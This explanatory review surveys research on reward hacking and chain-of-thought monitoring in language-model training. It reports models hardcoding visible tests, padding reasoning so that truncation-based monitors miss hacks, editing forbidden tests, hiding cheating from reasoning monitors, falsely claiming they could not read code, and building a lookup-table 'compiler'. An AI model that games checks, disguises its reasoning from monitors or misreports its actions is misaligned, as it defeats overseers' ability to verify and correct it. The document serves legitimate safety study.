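Zhou and Tao's experiment uses a language model and a behavior that developers want to prevent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 400 short Python problems. They showed the model one test per problem and rewarded it mainly for passing that test. They held out two more tests per problem as an independent check. The main way to cheat was *hardcoding*, or writing a program that simply returns the visible test's expected answer. The researchers counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the visible test and failed at least one held-out test.

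The policy had to write at least 40 words of reasoning before its program. The monitors assume that a model planning to hardcode settles on its program almost at once, while a real solution takes shape during the reasoning. To measure this, the researchers cut the reasoning after the first 25% and have a frozen copy of the policy write the program immediately from that point, four times. The score is the share of these programs that match the policy's final program, ignoring differences in spacing. If three out of four match, the score is 0.75, which suggests that the policy had settled on its program early.

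One monitor uses only the 25% cut. Another repeats the procedure at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% and takes a weighted average. During training, the policy makes eight attempts at each problem. An attempt that scores above the average of the eight loses one point for each standard deviation above that average.

Both monitors had some ability to recognize hacks before training began. Given one hack and one attempt that passed every test, both from a policy trained without a monitor, the single-cut monitor scored the hack higher about 73% of the time and the five-cut monitor about 75%. The researchers also tested a language model that read the problem, the reasoning and the program, but they did not train against it because it did no better than chance.

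The next table shows 128 attempts from the end of each training run.

| Monitor | Run | Median score | Hacks | Pass all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 98% | 0% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 93% | 1% |
| One cut | 2 | 0 | 13% | 30% |
| One cut | 3 | 0 | 9% | 34% |
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 16% | 42% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 94% | 1% |
| Five cuts | 3 | 0 | 88% | 3% |

Neither the median nor the average score shows how common hacks are in a run. The median is zero in all six monitored runs, though the share of hacks ranges from 9% to 94%. With the single cut, the run full of hacks had a lower average score (0.02) than the two runs with few hacks (0.13 and 0.15).

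The opening sentences suggest how a hack can score zero. In the second run with five cuts, all 128 attempts began with a remark about reading the tests carefully, and 119 of the 120 hacks hardcoded the visible test. In the first run with one cut, all 128 attempts began by describing the function. The policy had learned to open with filler like this and put off the hardcoded answer until after the cut. The frozen copy can't predict the final program from the filler, so its guesses don't match.

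Reading further into the text did not prevent this. The last of the five cuts comes after 90% of the reasoning, and a score of zero means that no guess matched at any cut. In most attempts, then, the hardcoded answer became predictable only in the last tenth of the reasoning or in the program itself. The model committed to its answer later in these runs, but the hacking stayed in the final program, which the score uses only for comparison.

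It is unclear whether the penalty reduced hacking in the other three runs. Only one run had no monitor, and it ended with 98% hacks. Zhou and Tao also had three runs with a third monitor that had almost no effect, and all three ended in hacking too. If the penalties made no difference, there would be a one-in-six chance that the three runs with few hacks all fell among the six with a working penalty. One of those six runs turned to hacking only at step 96 of 120, so the three with few hacks might have done so with more training. The researchers also replaced an earlier single-cut run that had collapsed into useless programs. With three runs per monitor, they claim only that both outcomes can occur at the same score, not how likely each is.

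The design also made a low score easy to reach. Because the penalty compares each attempt with others at the same problem, it always favors committing later than the rest of the group, no matter how late the group already commits. A group that commits equally early in all eight attempts is not penalized. The minimum length for the reasoning gives the policy an obvious place to put filler. The matching rule also lowers the score of honest work, since two correct programs can differ in a variable name, whereas short hardcoded ones tend to be identical. The zero scores are therefore partly a product of this setup, and a penalty with a fixed target might behave differently. Penalties based on a monitor's reading of the whole chain of thought raise further problems, because the policy can then change what it writes anywhere in the text.

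### A probe in the wrong place

The third monitor was a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. It was the best of the three before training and ranked a hack above a correct attempt about 78% of the time. In that test, the researchers read the probe at the end of the program. During training, the software added a question asking whether the model had answered truthfully and the reply "Yes", then read the probe.

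At this position, the probe's score stayed at about one in a billion from the first recorded step to the last, whatever the policy did. Because the score never varied, it could not influence training, and the three runs ended with 95% to 97% hacks. When Zhou and Tao later read the probe at the end of the program again, a few words earlier, the signal was largely still there. Its average score on these runs was between 0.58 and 0.68, not far below the 0.75 of the run without a monitor.

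The policy did not evade this monitor, because there was nothing to evade. But a developer looking only at the readout would have seen a probe that passed its test and then gave very low suspicion scores throughout training. Checking the probe on a few known hacks, at the position used in training, would have been enough to reveal the mistake.

Monitors that work before training can also fail during it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) penalized a policy whenever a probe or a language-model judge raised an alarm. The policy consistently learned to hack anyway, and its new ways of responding lowered the monitors' accuracy. Simulated monitors that were less accurate but made random errors gave better results, because a policy can't learn which hacks a random error will miss. Random samples have a similar advantage over fixed windows.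 A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to its value in training unless one also knows whether its errors are predictable.

### A search system with a 30-token limit

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in the search engine of a large short-video platform. When someone searches right after watching a video, a language model rewrites the query to take the video into account. After a cooking video, for example, it might turn "sauce" into "tomato sauce for pasta". The platform's own relevance model provides the reward by scoring how well the rewritten query matches videos that users tend to click, compared with videos they ignore and random ones. The platform cuts rewrites off at 30 tokens, and the relevance model scores only the text that remains.

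During a pilot, the reward kept improving while rewrites got longer every week and more and more of them hit the length limit. The developers noticed this because they were also measuring average length and the share of rewrites cut off at the limit, neither of which was part of the reward at the time.

Wen, Sun and colleagues give two explanations. First, the model had learned to hedge by adding phrases that covered several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gives slightly higher scores to text that shares words with a video, and the videos people clicked covered more topics than those they ignored, so hedging raised the reward. Second, the relevance model could not distinguish rewrites that had ended naturally from those that had been cut off, so reaching the limit was not penalized.

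They then added a mild penalty for length and for hitting the limit. A rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses about 3% of its reward. They trained two models on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without, and tested both on the following week. The penalty reduced the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%, and the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens.

The rising share of cut-off rewrites is closer to neglect than to relocation, although it resembles relocation because the reward covered only the beginning of a text and the model kept writing up to that limit. The system stopped generating at the same 30 tokens that the relevance model read, and the search engine used the same capped version, so there was no unchecked text for behavior to move into. The reward failed to account for whether the checked text was complete. The hedging was reward hacking within the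 checked part, since it appeared in the text that the relevance model scored and it raised the score.

Some of the lengthening may have been drift. When length was penalized, the relevance model scored the rewrites about 5% higher for relevance to the clicked videos. That score should have fallen if hedging had been an effective way to earn reward. The overall reward also rose by 1.3%, but the penalty is part of that reward and would by itself add about that much. With only one model of each kind, the difference in relevance could be due to chance.

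The developers still required length and the cut-off rate to be within set limits before they released a new model. Over the next five months, they trained 20 candidates and released 16. They held back three because length, the cut-off rate or one of two other measures of the output was outside its limits, although the reward had not fallen. But length and cut-offs now affect the reward, so they are no longer an independent check, and a model trained on them could find some other way to pad its rewrites.

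To test whether optimized behavior moves to the unchecked part of a text, researchers could let the model write 60 tokens, reward only the first 30, and compare the second half with the output of a model rewarded on all 60. Wen, Sun and colleagues had no practical reason to run this test, because the search engine uses only the first 30 tokens.

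## Training experiments: checking the answer, the reasoning or both

Zhou and Tao's monitors predicted the final program from truncated reasoning, and some policies learned to delay the hardcoded answer until after the cutoff. A monitor that reads all of the reasoning avoids this gap, but its coverage is still partial if it doesn't also check what the model does.

### Penalizing the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) compared two monitors on an advanced OpenAI model while it was being trained on coding tasks. Both monitors were GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, instructed to look for cheating on tests. One read only the tool calls and final outputs, and the other also read the chain of thought. The model had discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task. It could end the program before all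 the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip the tests. The researchers could find both tricks afterward with a simple text search, so they knew which runs contained them. The monitor that read the chain of thought caught 95% of these runs, and the other caught 60%.

Both monitors had access to the code containing the tricks, so the reasoning mainly helped GPT-4o recognize them as tricks. These figures cover only two crude tricks, and nobody knows how many subtler ones both monitors missed.

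The researchers then trained a less advanced model with a monitor as part of the reward. The monitor read only the model's chain of thought. The model could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade it. A run counted as cheating if the program passed every test but failed at least one after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. This was an independent check on the model's actions, which the monitor never saw.

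When the monitor was not part of the reward, the model cheated more and more, and wrote openly about it. By halfway through training, the monitor could recognize almost every cheating run from the reasoning alone. When the monitor was part of the reward, the model earned its reward only if all tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm. That model cheated less and wrote more honest solutions, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the model considered several plausible repairs and files to check, then changed a test so that it would pass.

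Baker and colleagues also let both models retry each task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. At first, the model trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the other model and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among its accepted attempts began to rise quickly. The researchers could see this turning point only because they had built tasks where a program could detect the cheating. A developer with only the monitor's output would not know when to stop training.

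The cheating was disguised rather than moved. It had always been in the actions, which the monitor did not read. If it had moved there from elsewhere, the actions would have contained more cheating than in the run without the monitor, but they contained less. The reasoning changed instead, so that the monitor read all of it but no longer recognized that it led to a cheat. The planning may have moved into the network's internal computation, but the experiment did not measure that, and changing a test may take very little planning anyway. Baker and colleagues expect complex hacks to be harder to carry out without written reasoning, but less so as models improve.

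Training against a monitor can also make a model honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a probe as a lie detector. They valued an undetected lie at 2 points, a true answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches every lie with the same probability p, a lie is worth

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

on average, which is more than a true answer only when p is below one third. Yet with reinforcement learning, more than 85% of the policies' answers were lies once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the original data. The policies had found lies that the detector usually missed.

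When the detector caught 95% of the original lies, only 8% of a policy's answers were lies. A strong penalty for drifting away from the starting model also kept policies honest. Training on a fixed set of answer pairs, instead of the model's own attempts, also helped, keeping lies below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave think this method gives the model too little opportunity to learn which lies go undetected. An undetected lie was still the most valuable answer in all these cases, so the incentive to lie remained.

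### Penalizing only the answer

If penalizing the reasoning teaches models to disguise it, developers could penalize only the answers. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) showed in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this can still change the reasoning, for two reasons.

One reason is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a phrase that becomes rarer in the answer can become rarer in the reasoning too.

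The other is that the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Suppose the payroll company penalizes its agent by one point whenever the closing report mentions a disabled test. The report mentions the disabling 80% of the time when the agent's reasoning does, but only 20% of the time when the reasoning leaves it out. The agent therefore loses an average of 0.8 points when its reasoning mentions the disabling and 0.2 when it doesn't. Training reinforces each attempt as a whole, so it favors reasoning that leaves out the disabling, even though nobody has scored the reasoning.

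In early experiments, Drori and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to work out which objects set off a detector, and penalized it for using the word "detector" in its answer. The word also became rarer in the model's reasoning and, in some runs, disappeared from it.

In a second experiment, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid and submit the number to a checking program. The researchers had altered the expected answers so that the model could pass only by cheating, either by reading the expected answer in the program's code or by changing the code. A judge read the short explanation that came with each command, but not the command or the model's reasoning, and the model lost reward if it mentioned reading the code. The model continued to read the code but mentioned doing so less often in both its explanations and its reasoning. In most runs, it claimed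 that it could not read the code during the same turn that it read it.

The penalty lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, but the model may not need to mention the code in its reasoning to do well. In one run four times as long, its reasoning hardly mentioned the code, and it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with an average of about 83% in the shorter runs.

Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each mechanism. The first addresses the shared weights by having one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, which requires training and running two models. In the early experiments, this preserved the word "detector" in some runs but not in others. The mixed result is unsurprising if both models still learn from the same total reward, because the reasoning model can still get more reward by steering the other toward harmless answers. The second remedy addresses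 this by applying the penalty only to the part of the training update that concerns the answer, so the reasoning is trained only on task success. The drawback is that the penalty can no longer teach the model to reason its way to a better answer. In the paper's three environments (the terminal task, questions with hints and a polynomial problem), the remedies gave a better combination of task success and readable reasoning than ordinary training.

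Drori and colleagues concede that training really removed the penalized behavior in the polynomial problem, so there was nothing left to hide in the reasoning. In the terminal task, it removed only the signs of the behavior. Neither result fits the idea that behavior simply moves to the unchecked part, because the training pressure spread to the unchecked reasoning too. Only an independent check, such as a record of whether the model opened the file, can distinguish the two outcomes.

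The effect can also extend to tasks outside training. In *Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks* (Mitrani Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues, 2026), models learned to exploit leaked information without mentioning it in their reasoning. They did the same on new tasks, even when the penalty in training had applied only to their final actions.

Spillover can occur without a penalty. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short stories, using a reward model that scored only the story. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of reasoning texts that named the online forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. The experiment does not show whether mentioning the forum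 led to higher-scoring stories or was a harmless habit that spread along with the other changes.

During training on a second task, counseling patients, Baldo and colleagues had another language model look for patterns that the reward model seemed to favor and write penalties for them. It found 20, including asking several questions in one reply. With the penalties, the trained policy's replies showed fewer than two of these patterns on average, compared with more than four without them. The policy also ended with a higher score on an outside benchmark not used in training.

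They also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 examples that marked the known patterns as bad. A policy trained on the new model still hacked it, mostly with different patterns. This resembles relocation from patterns the reward model had learned to penalize to others it still rewarded, but with only one run per reward model, the patterns might differ partly by chance.

Spillover from answers to reasoning is also incomplete. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work that found unsafe content more often in models' reasoning than in their final answers. If training on safe answers had cleaned up the reasoning to the same extent, this gap would not exist. However, the comparison covers only finished models, so it does not show how much unsafe content the reasoning would have contained without the training.

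### Hacks that the reasoning never mentioned

Models may leave a hack out of their reasoning even when no monitor or penalty has given them a reason to. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on faulty rewards that scored only the output, and trained control models on the correct rewards. There were three tasks:

- **Length.** The instructions set a word limit, but the faulty reward paid only for exceeding it.
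- **Judging.** The model compared two answers that people liked equally, and the faulty reward favored whichever came from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- **Coding.** The faulty reward paid for programs that passed some of the tests but not all of them.

With the faulty rewards, the models hacked in at least 93% of attempts on the first two tasks and at least 59% on the coding task. The control models never hacked on the first two tasks and hacked in at most 15% of attempts on the coding task. A separate monitor read the instructions and the reasoning and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal. On average, it flagged only 18% of the hacks.

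The reasoning usually followed the instructions. On the length task, models planned how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times as many words as allowed. On the coding task, the monitor did better when the reasoning contained a draft of the program, but in some runs the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code". A stronger monitor helped somewhat with length and coding, but not with judging, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. The problem remained when the models could not see the word limit, so it does not depend on instructions that contradict the reward.

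Nothing in these runs had rewarded the models for getting past the monitor, so their reasoning was uninformative but not a disguise. A low alarm rate after training against a monitor therefore doesn't prove that the monitor caused the low rate. Baker and colleagues could attribute theirs to the monitor because their unmonitored model wrote openly about its plans to cheat. The two experiments may differ because their hacks require different amounts of planning. Writing down a plan helps an agent cheat on the tests, since it has to find the right file and change it over several steps, whereas a model needs no plan to write too many words or favor Gemini.

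Yan and Hewitt also tested a way to make such hacks visible. They gave a language model examples of a policy's outputs and their rewards, and asked it to describe what the reward seemed to favor. Then they retrained the policy from the start, adding this description to half of the prompts. When they trained on the responses to those prompts, they removed the description but kept the reasoning that referred to it, so that the policy would learn to write about the reward without being given the description. The monitor then flagged 85% of the hacks on average, and some models wrote explicitly that they needed to produce a faulty program.

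The models still hacked in 79% of attempts, down from 87%, so the method mainly exposes the hacking. It also caused false alarms in the judging task, where the correct reward favored an even split between the two answers. Models trained on that reward began to write that they should aim for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged this as a hidden goal.

### When the two rewards conflict

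Some of these experiments ended with honest behavior, some with hidden cheating and some with no change in the reasoning at all. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, offer a way to predict which to expect. They split the reward into a part that depends on the outcome and a part that depends on the reasoning, and ask how the two relate:

- They are *aligned* if the reasoning that earns reward also helps the model reach a high-scoring outcome. Training should then make the reasoning more informative.
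- They are *orthogonal* if the reward for the reasoning concerns something that makes no difference to the outcome, such as its tone. Training should leave the reasoning about as informative as before.
- They are *in conflict* if a high-scoring outcome calls for reasoning that the other part of the reward penalizes. The model can satisfy both parts only by doing one thing and writing another.

Kaufmann and colleagues classified a set of training tasks in this way before training any models. Conflicting rewards did make the reasoning less informative, and they were also hard for models to optimize. The second finding fits Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the penalty reduced cheating before the model learned to disguise it.

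*Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) reports results that fit the same scheme. Common training incentives, such as a penalty for long reasoning, had no consistent effect on how well a monitor could predict a hidden fact from the model's reasoning. Penalizing the model when the monitor was accurate did lower the monitor's accuracy. But rewarding the model for helping the monitor did not reliably raise it, so aligned rewards may be less dependable than the scheme implies.

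The next table applies the question to four of the experiments.

| Experiment | Does the hack pay? | Does writing about it cost reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, no monitor | yes | no | frequent cheating, openly planned |
| Coding tasks, monitor on the reasoning | yes | yes | less cheating, almost all of it hidden |
| Terminal task, penalty on the explanations | yes | indirectly | cheating continues, mentioned less often |
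| Faulty rewards, no penalty on any text | yes | no | frequent hacking, mostly unmentioned |

The second and third rows show conflict. In the third, nobody scored the reasoning, but spillover from the explanations still created a penalty on it. A developer who classifies rewards by what they officially score would miss that penalty. The fourth row does not fit the scheme, because no part of the reward concerned the reasoning, directly or indirectly. Removing the conflict therefore protects useful reasoning only if the model had a reason to write it.

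For the payroll company, the scheme suggests starting with how the outcome is rewarded. If disabling a test earns a full point, a penalty for writing about it conflicts with that reward. If the company also runs the original tests on the finished program and gives the reward only when they pass, disabling a test earns nothing, so the agent loses nothing by giving up both the act and the plan. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, conflict alone wasn't enough to make the policies lie. Undetected lying was rewarded in all of the experiments, but the policies turned to lying only when the detector was weak enough and they had enough freedom to find its blind spots.

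### Reasoning in commercial training runs

Most of these experiments involve small models or tasks built to invite cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) instead looked at two of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs, using 13 evaluations to test how well a monitor could predict a model's behavior from its reasoning. Predictions improved early in training and did not get materially worse later. Two runs at one company are not much evidence, and OpenAI does not rule out a decline with much more training.

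Developers have also penalized reasoning by accident. OpenAI discovered that some of the language models scoring outputs during training could see the chain of thought. This affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models being trained. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its Claude models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (CoT means chain of thought, and RL means reinforcement learning).

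OpenAI found no measurable effect of the reasoning on the scores, and no drop in how well monitors could predict the models' behavior. For a smaller model, it also repeated the training without the mistake and got the same result. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account, largely agreed that serious damage was unlikely, but pointed out that the evidence could miss a narrow effect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the scoring model marked it down only then, the average score would hardly move, but training could still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The evaluations would not detect the loss, because the rest of the reasoning would be as informative as before.

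The reviewers estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had suppressed something of this kind. They thought it very plausible that the reasoning is affected more by spillover from rewards on outputs and by training on text written by earlier models, which can pass on whatever those models had learned to leave out. A company can't prevent either of these by hiding the reasoning from its scoring models.

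## Coding agents: test suites as a sample of the required behavior

Developers who can't read all the code an agent writes judge it mainly by whether it passes tests. A *test suite* is a set of inputs with the results the program should produce for them. It is a partial-coverage monitor because it contains only a few of the inputs the program will have to handle. Suppose a payroll program calculates monthly pay from the hours worked (0 to 200), one of 50 wage levels, one of 10 tax classes and 0 to 30 days of leave. There are about 3.1 million possible combinations. If the suite tests 100 of them, coverage is 1 for those 100 and 0 for the rest.

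Testing works anyway because code that calculates the correct pay for 160 hours usually does so for 161. But this depends on how the program passes the tests. A program that stores the 100 expected results passes the same tests as one that does the arithmetic, but fails on all other inputs. Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem a decade ago, when their systems searched for patches that passed a test suite and often found ones that deleted functions no test used.

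### The gap between visible and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). Each task came with a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of a single feature. In the database task, for example, one test might join two tables and another might group rows. An average of 93 held-out tests per task combined these features, as in a query that joins two tables and groups the result. The specification requires the features to work together, and the reference solutions pass both sets of tests. The researchers measured the gap between the two pass rates, visible minus held-out.

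The tests covered OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode with several other companies' models. Nearly all of them had visible scores close to 100%, so those scores were of little use for telling which programs were good. The held-out scores varied widely. Models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps between the two scores, but even the strongest models had a gap. Claude Code's was between 43 and 48 points under each of three search strategies.

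The largest gaps grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, or about 50 points between the JSON parser and the kernel. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Tasks under 10,000 lines also had about ten visible tests per 1,000 lines, while tasks over 25,000 lines had about one, so some of the growth may come from sparser testing rather than program length.

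### Longer searches and more tests

In these experiments, an outer program had the agent revise its code repeatedly. Two of the three search strategies used the visible score to decide which version to keep or build on. Longer searches did not close the gap. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap grew in the later steps, and the largest gaps often did too.

In the C compiler task, a search chose a much worse program because it scored higher on the visible tests. Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" only looked up each input and returned the stored output. The search chose this version, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

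An earlier study by the same team, included with SpecBench, tracked the gap over time. Agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. They could see how fast each program ran by itself, while the held-out measure was how fast a whole AI model trained with it. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that improved on the held-out one by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and 58 after 100. Some of these cases may not be exploits, since a faster component may make no difference to a model that spends most of its time on something else. Prompting the agent to review its own work for signs of reward hacking helped in some settings and made things worse in others.

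The obvious remedy is to show agents more of the required behavior. Zhao and colleagues tested this while keeping the held-out tests the same. The agents first worked with the single-feature tests, then with additional tests that combined features, and finally with combination tests about as hard as the held-out ones. Adding combination tests reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 in the SQL database task, but increased it by 25 points in the C compiler task and barely changed it on several others.

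Their explanation is that richer tests help an agent that can do the work but has had no signal to do it. When the combinations are difficult, more tests help little, and a larger set of conflicting demands can make the code worse. This is plausible, but the results for individual tasks are unreliable. The SQL task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points, and in other runs of the compiler task the gap ranged from 0 to 99 points. The gap would also shrink if harder visible tests lowered the visible score without improving the program.

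Adding more tests still leaves nearly all inputs untested. If the suite is fixed and the agent can see it, a program can pass any number of tests by storing the expected results. Drawing new inputs for each evaluation would prevent this, for the same reason that random samples prevent planning around a fixed window. Each new input then needs a known correct output. GCC could supply these outputs for a C compiler, but most new software has no such reference.

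Feedback from visible tests cannot help a model fix a fault that none of them reveals. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* is a 2026 study of code that has to be both correct and secure. Depending on the method, 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones. With one method, all 55 first drafts passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them, and five failed the hidden tests.

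Agents could write the missing tests themselves, but they are not yet very good at it. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had six models write test suites from specifications, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored 55.5% on the main metric. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a model wrote tests to strengthen weak suites, and 62% of the usable tests failed on the correct program. Adding such tests without checking them would penalize agents for correct work.

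### Inability, neglect or exploitation

SpecBench calls the gap between visible and held-out scores the "reward hacking gap", but the gap can have several causes. An agent may be unable to make the features work together. It may be able to but neglect to do so, stopping once the visible tests pass. Or it may write code that targets the tests. These four programs from SpecBench show how little we can infer about the cause from the gap.

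| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C "compiler" with stored results | 97% | 0% | 97 | memorized the visible tests |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | unfinished |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% | 65 | features work only separately |
| Claude's C Compiler | 98% | 83% | 15 | accepts invalid programs |

A small gap isn't necessarily good, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The unfinished compiler's gap was only 10 points, although it failed more than half of the held-out tests.

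The last program in the table is a 186,000-line compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, with a well-known suite of more than 900 valid C programs as its target. The finished compiler handled nearly all valid programs in the held-out tests, but it also accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that declares the same variable twice. This gap is a result of neglect, because the original suite gave no credit for rejecting invalid code. It does not come from exploiting SpecBench's visible tests, since nobody had optimized the compiler against SpecBench.

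Zhao and colleagues also read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but not together, or the program failed on unusual inputs. The weaker models' results suggest inability, because those models passed nearly as many visible tests as the stronger ones but failed more of the harder, held-out tests. In the coverage experiment, if an agent did much better on held-out tests after seeing similar ones, it was probably already able to do the work. The SQL result fits this explanation, while the tasks where more tests made no difference are consistent with inability. A direct test would give the same agents the specification without any visible tests, but SpecBench does not include this comparison.

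In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) separate ordinary mistakes from exploitation by examining the code. They gave small models short programming problems with up to three visible tests each and kept the remaining tests hidden. Another language model then examined the programs that passed the visible tests. It flagged a program only if the program copied values from the tests or returned fixed answers meant to satisfy them. It did not flag a program just for failing the hidden tests.

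One flagged program was supposed to calculate a result from any list of numbers. It returned 6 for the list in the first visible test, 14 for the list in the second, and 0 for every other list. Another program, which the researchers did not count as reward hacking, had to lower and rearrange numbers so that the smallest became 1. It used a general method but omitted the step that sets the smallest number to 1. It passed the visible tests because every list in them already contained a 1. Both programs fail on untested inputs, but only the first was written to fit the tests. The language model's judgments agreed moderately to substantially with those of human annotators, so the rates based on them are approximate.

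### How exploitation grows during training

Those programs came from models at different stages of training, and the training had rewarded cheating on another task. In Countdown-Code's main task, a model has to use arithmetic to reach a target number from a few given numbers, using each once, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The puzzle is in one file and the test that checks the answer is in another. The model can edit both files, and it earns the reward when the test passes. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test to accept any answer, or changing the target to a number it can reach. The researchers can always tell whether it solved the original puzzle.

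They trained eight models on this task with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then repeated the experiment with models first trained on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions passed the test, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, passed by cheating. This was enough for nearly all the larger models to learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts and solved fewer of the original puzzles as the cheating spread. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the initial training data, this model hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

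The cheating carried over to the ordinary programming problems, but in a different form. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share with copied or fixed answers rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for a related coding model. On harder problems, the share reached at most 14%.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured both pass rates throughout the training of a 14-billion-parameter coding model that was rewarded for passing an incomplete set of tests. The software that ran the tests had three weaknesses. For example, a program could return a special object that counts as equal to any expected answer. The model saw neither the tests nor a list of the weaknesses. Its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it rose to 49% by about step 100 and then fell to 12%. In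 between, the model wrote more and more programs that passed the incomplete tests without hacking them but passed only some of the complete tests. Outright hacks became common from about step 164.

At step 180, the researchers copied the model and trained the copies further with different rewards. The copy rewarded for passing the complete tests almost stopped hacking within 20 steps, and nearly half of its programs eventually passed both sets of tests. Because the copies started identical, the different rewards must have caused the difference in behavior. But the model could still use the tricks it had learned. When the researchers brought back the incomplete tests, hacking returned to a quarter of all attempts within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

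In each of three more copies, the researchers fixed two of the weaknesses and left one open. These copies show the clearest case of relocation in the coding experiments. Hacks that used the open weakness rose to between 49% and 61% of all attempts. With all three weaknesses open, hacks of every kind made up about 65% of attempts, an average of about 22% per weakness. The model therefore used the remaining trick far more than it would have if the others had stayed open. It could easily substitute one trick for another, just as Ecuadorian taxpayers could change their reported costs instead of their reported revenue.

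Hiding the tests therefore does not prevent exploitation, although it can encourage better habits. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that, before training with a hidden grader, tested only the kind of input its program already supported. After training, it started with an example from the specification and then looked for cases that might break its program. Because the grader was hidden, the model's own tests were its best evidence about its reward. This is an illustration from one task, so it does not show how often training has this effect.

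*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) reports a larger experiment on realistic repair tasks from open-source projects. Without a monitor, the model's pass rate could stay high late in training while the share of passes without shortcuts fell sharply. The team then added a monitor that read the record of each run and penalized shortcuts such as looking up the published solution. On three benchmarks, passes with a shortcut fell from 29% to under 1% of runs, and passes without one rose from 40% to 61%.

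The monitor that shaped the training also decided which passes counted as clean in these figures, so a model that had learned to disguise its shortcuts would get a similar result. But total passes fell from 69% to 61%, which suggests that the model did lose some shortcuts, since disguising them would not have reduced the total.

In an earlier review of runs from its training tasks, the team found that agents tailored their work to the visible tests in 30% of runs. Those runs succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 60% overall, so this kind of overfitting didn't seem to help, though agents may also resort to it more on difficult tasks. Agents found the published solution in only 4% of runs, but those runs succeeded 72% of the time.

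### What the tests permit and what agents do

Audits can measure how often a test suite accepts wrong programs. Rajan audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, by asking a model to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the reported fault. The audit then ran each patch that passed alongside the official fix to see whether they behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently for 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 58%. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives to the official fix. Sonnet 5.5's figure is 22% if only differences on inputs mentioned in the fault report count.

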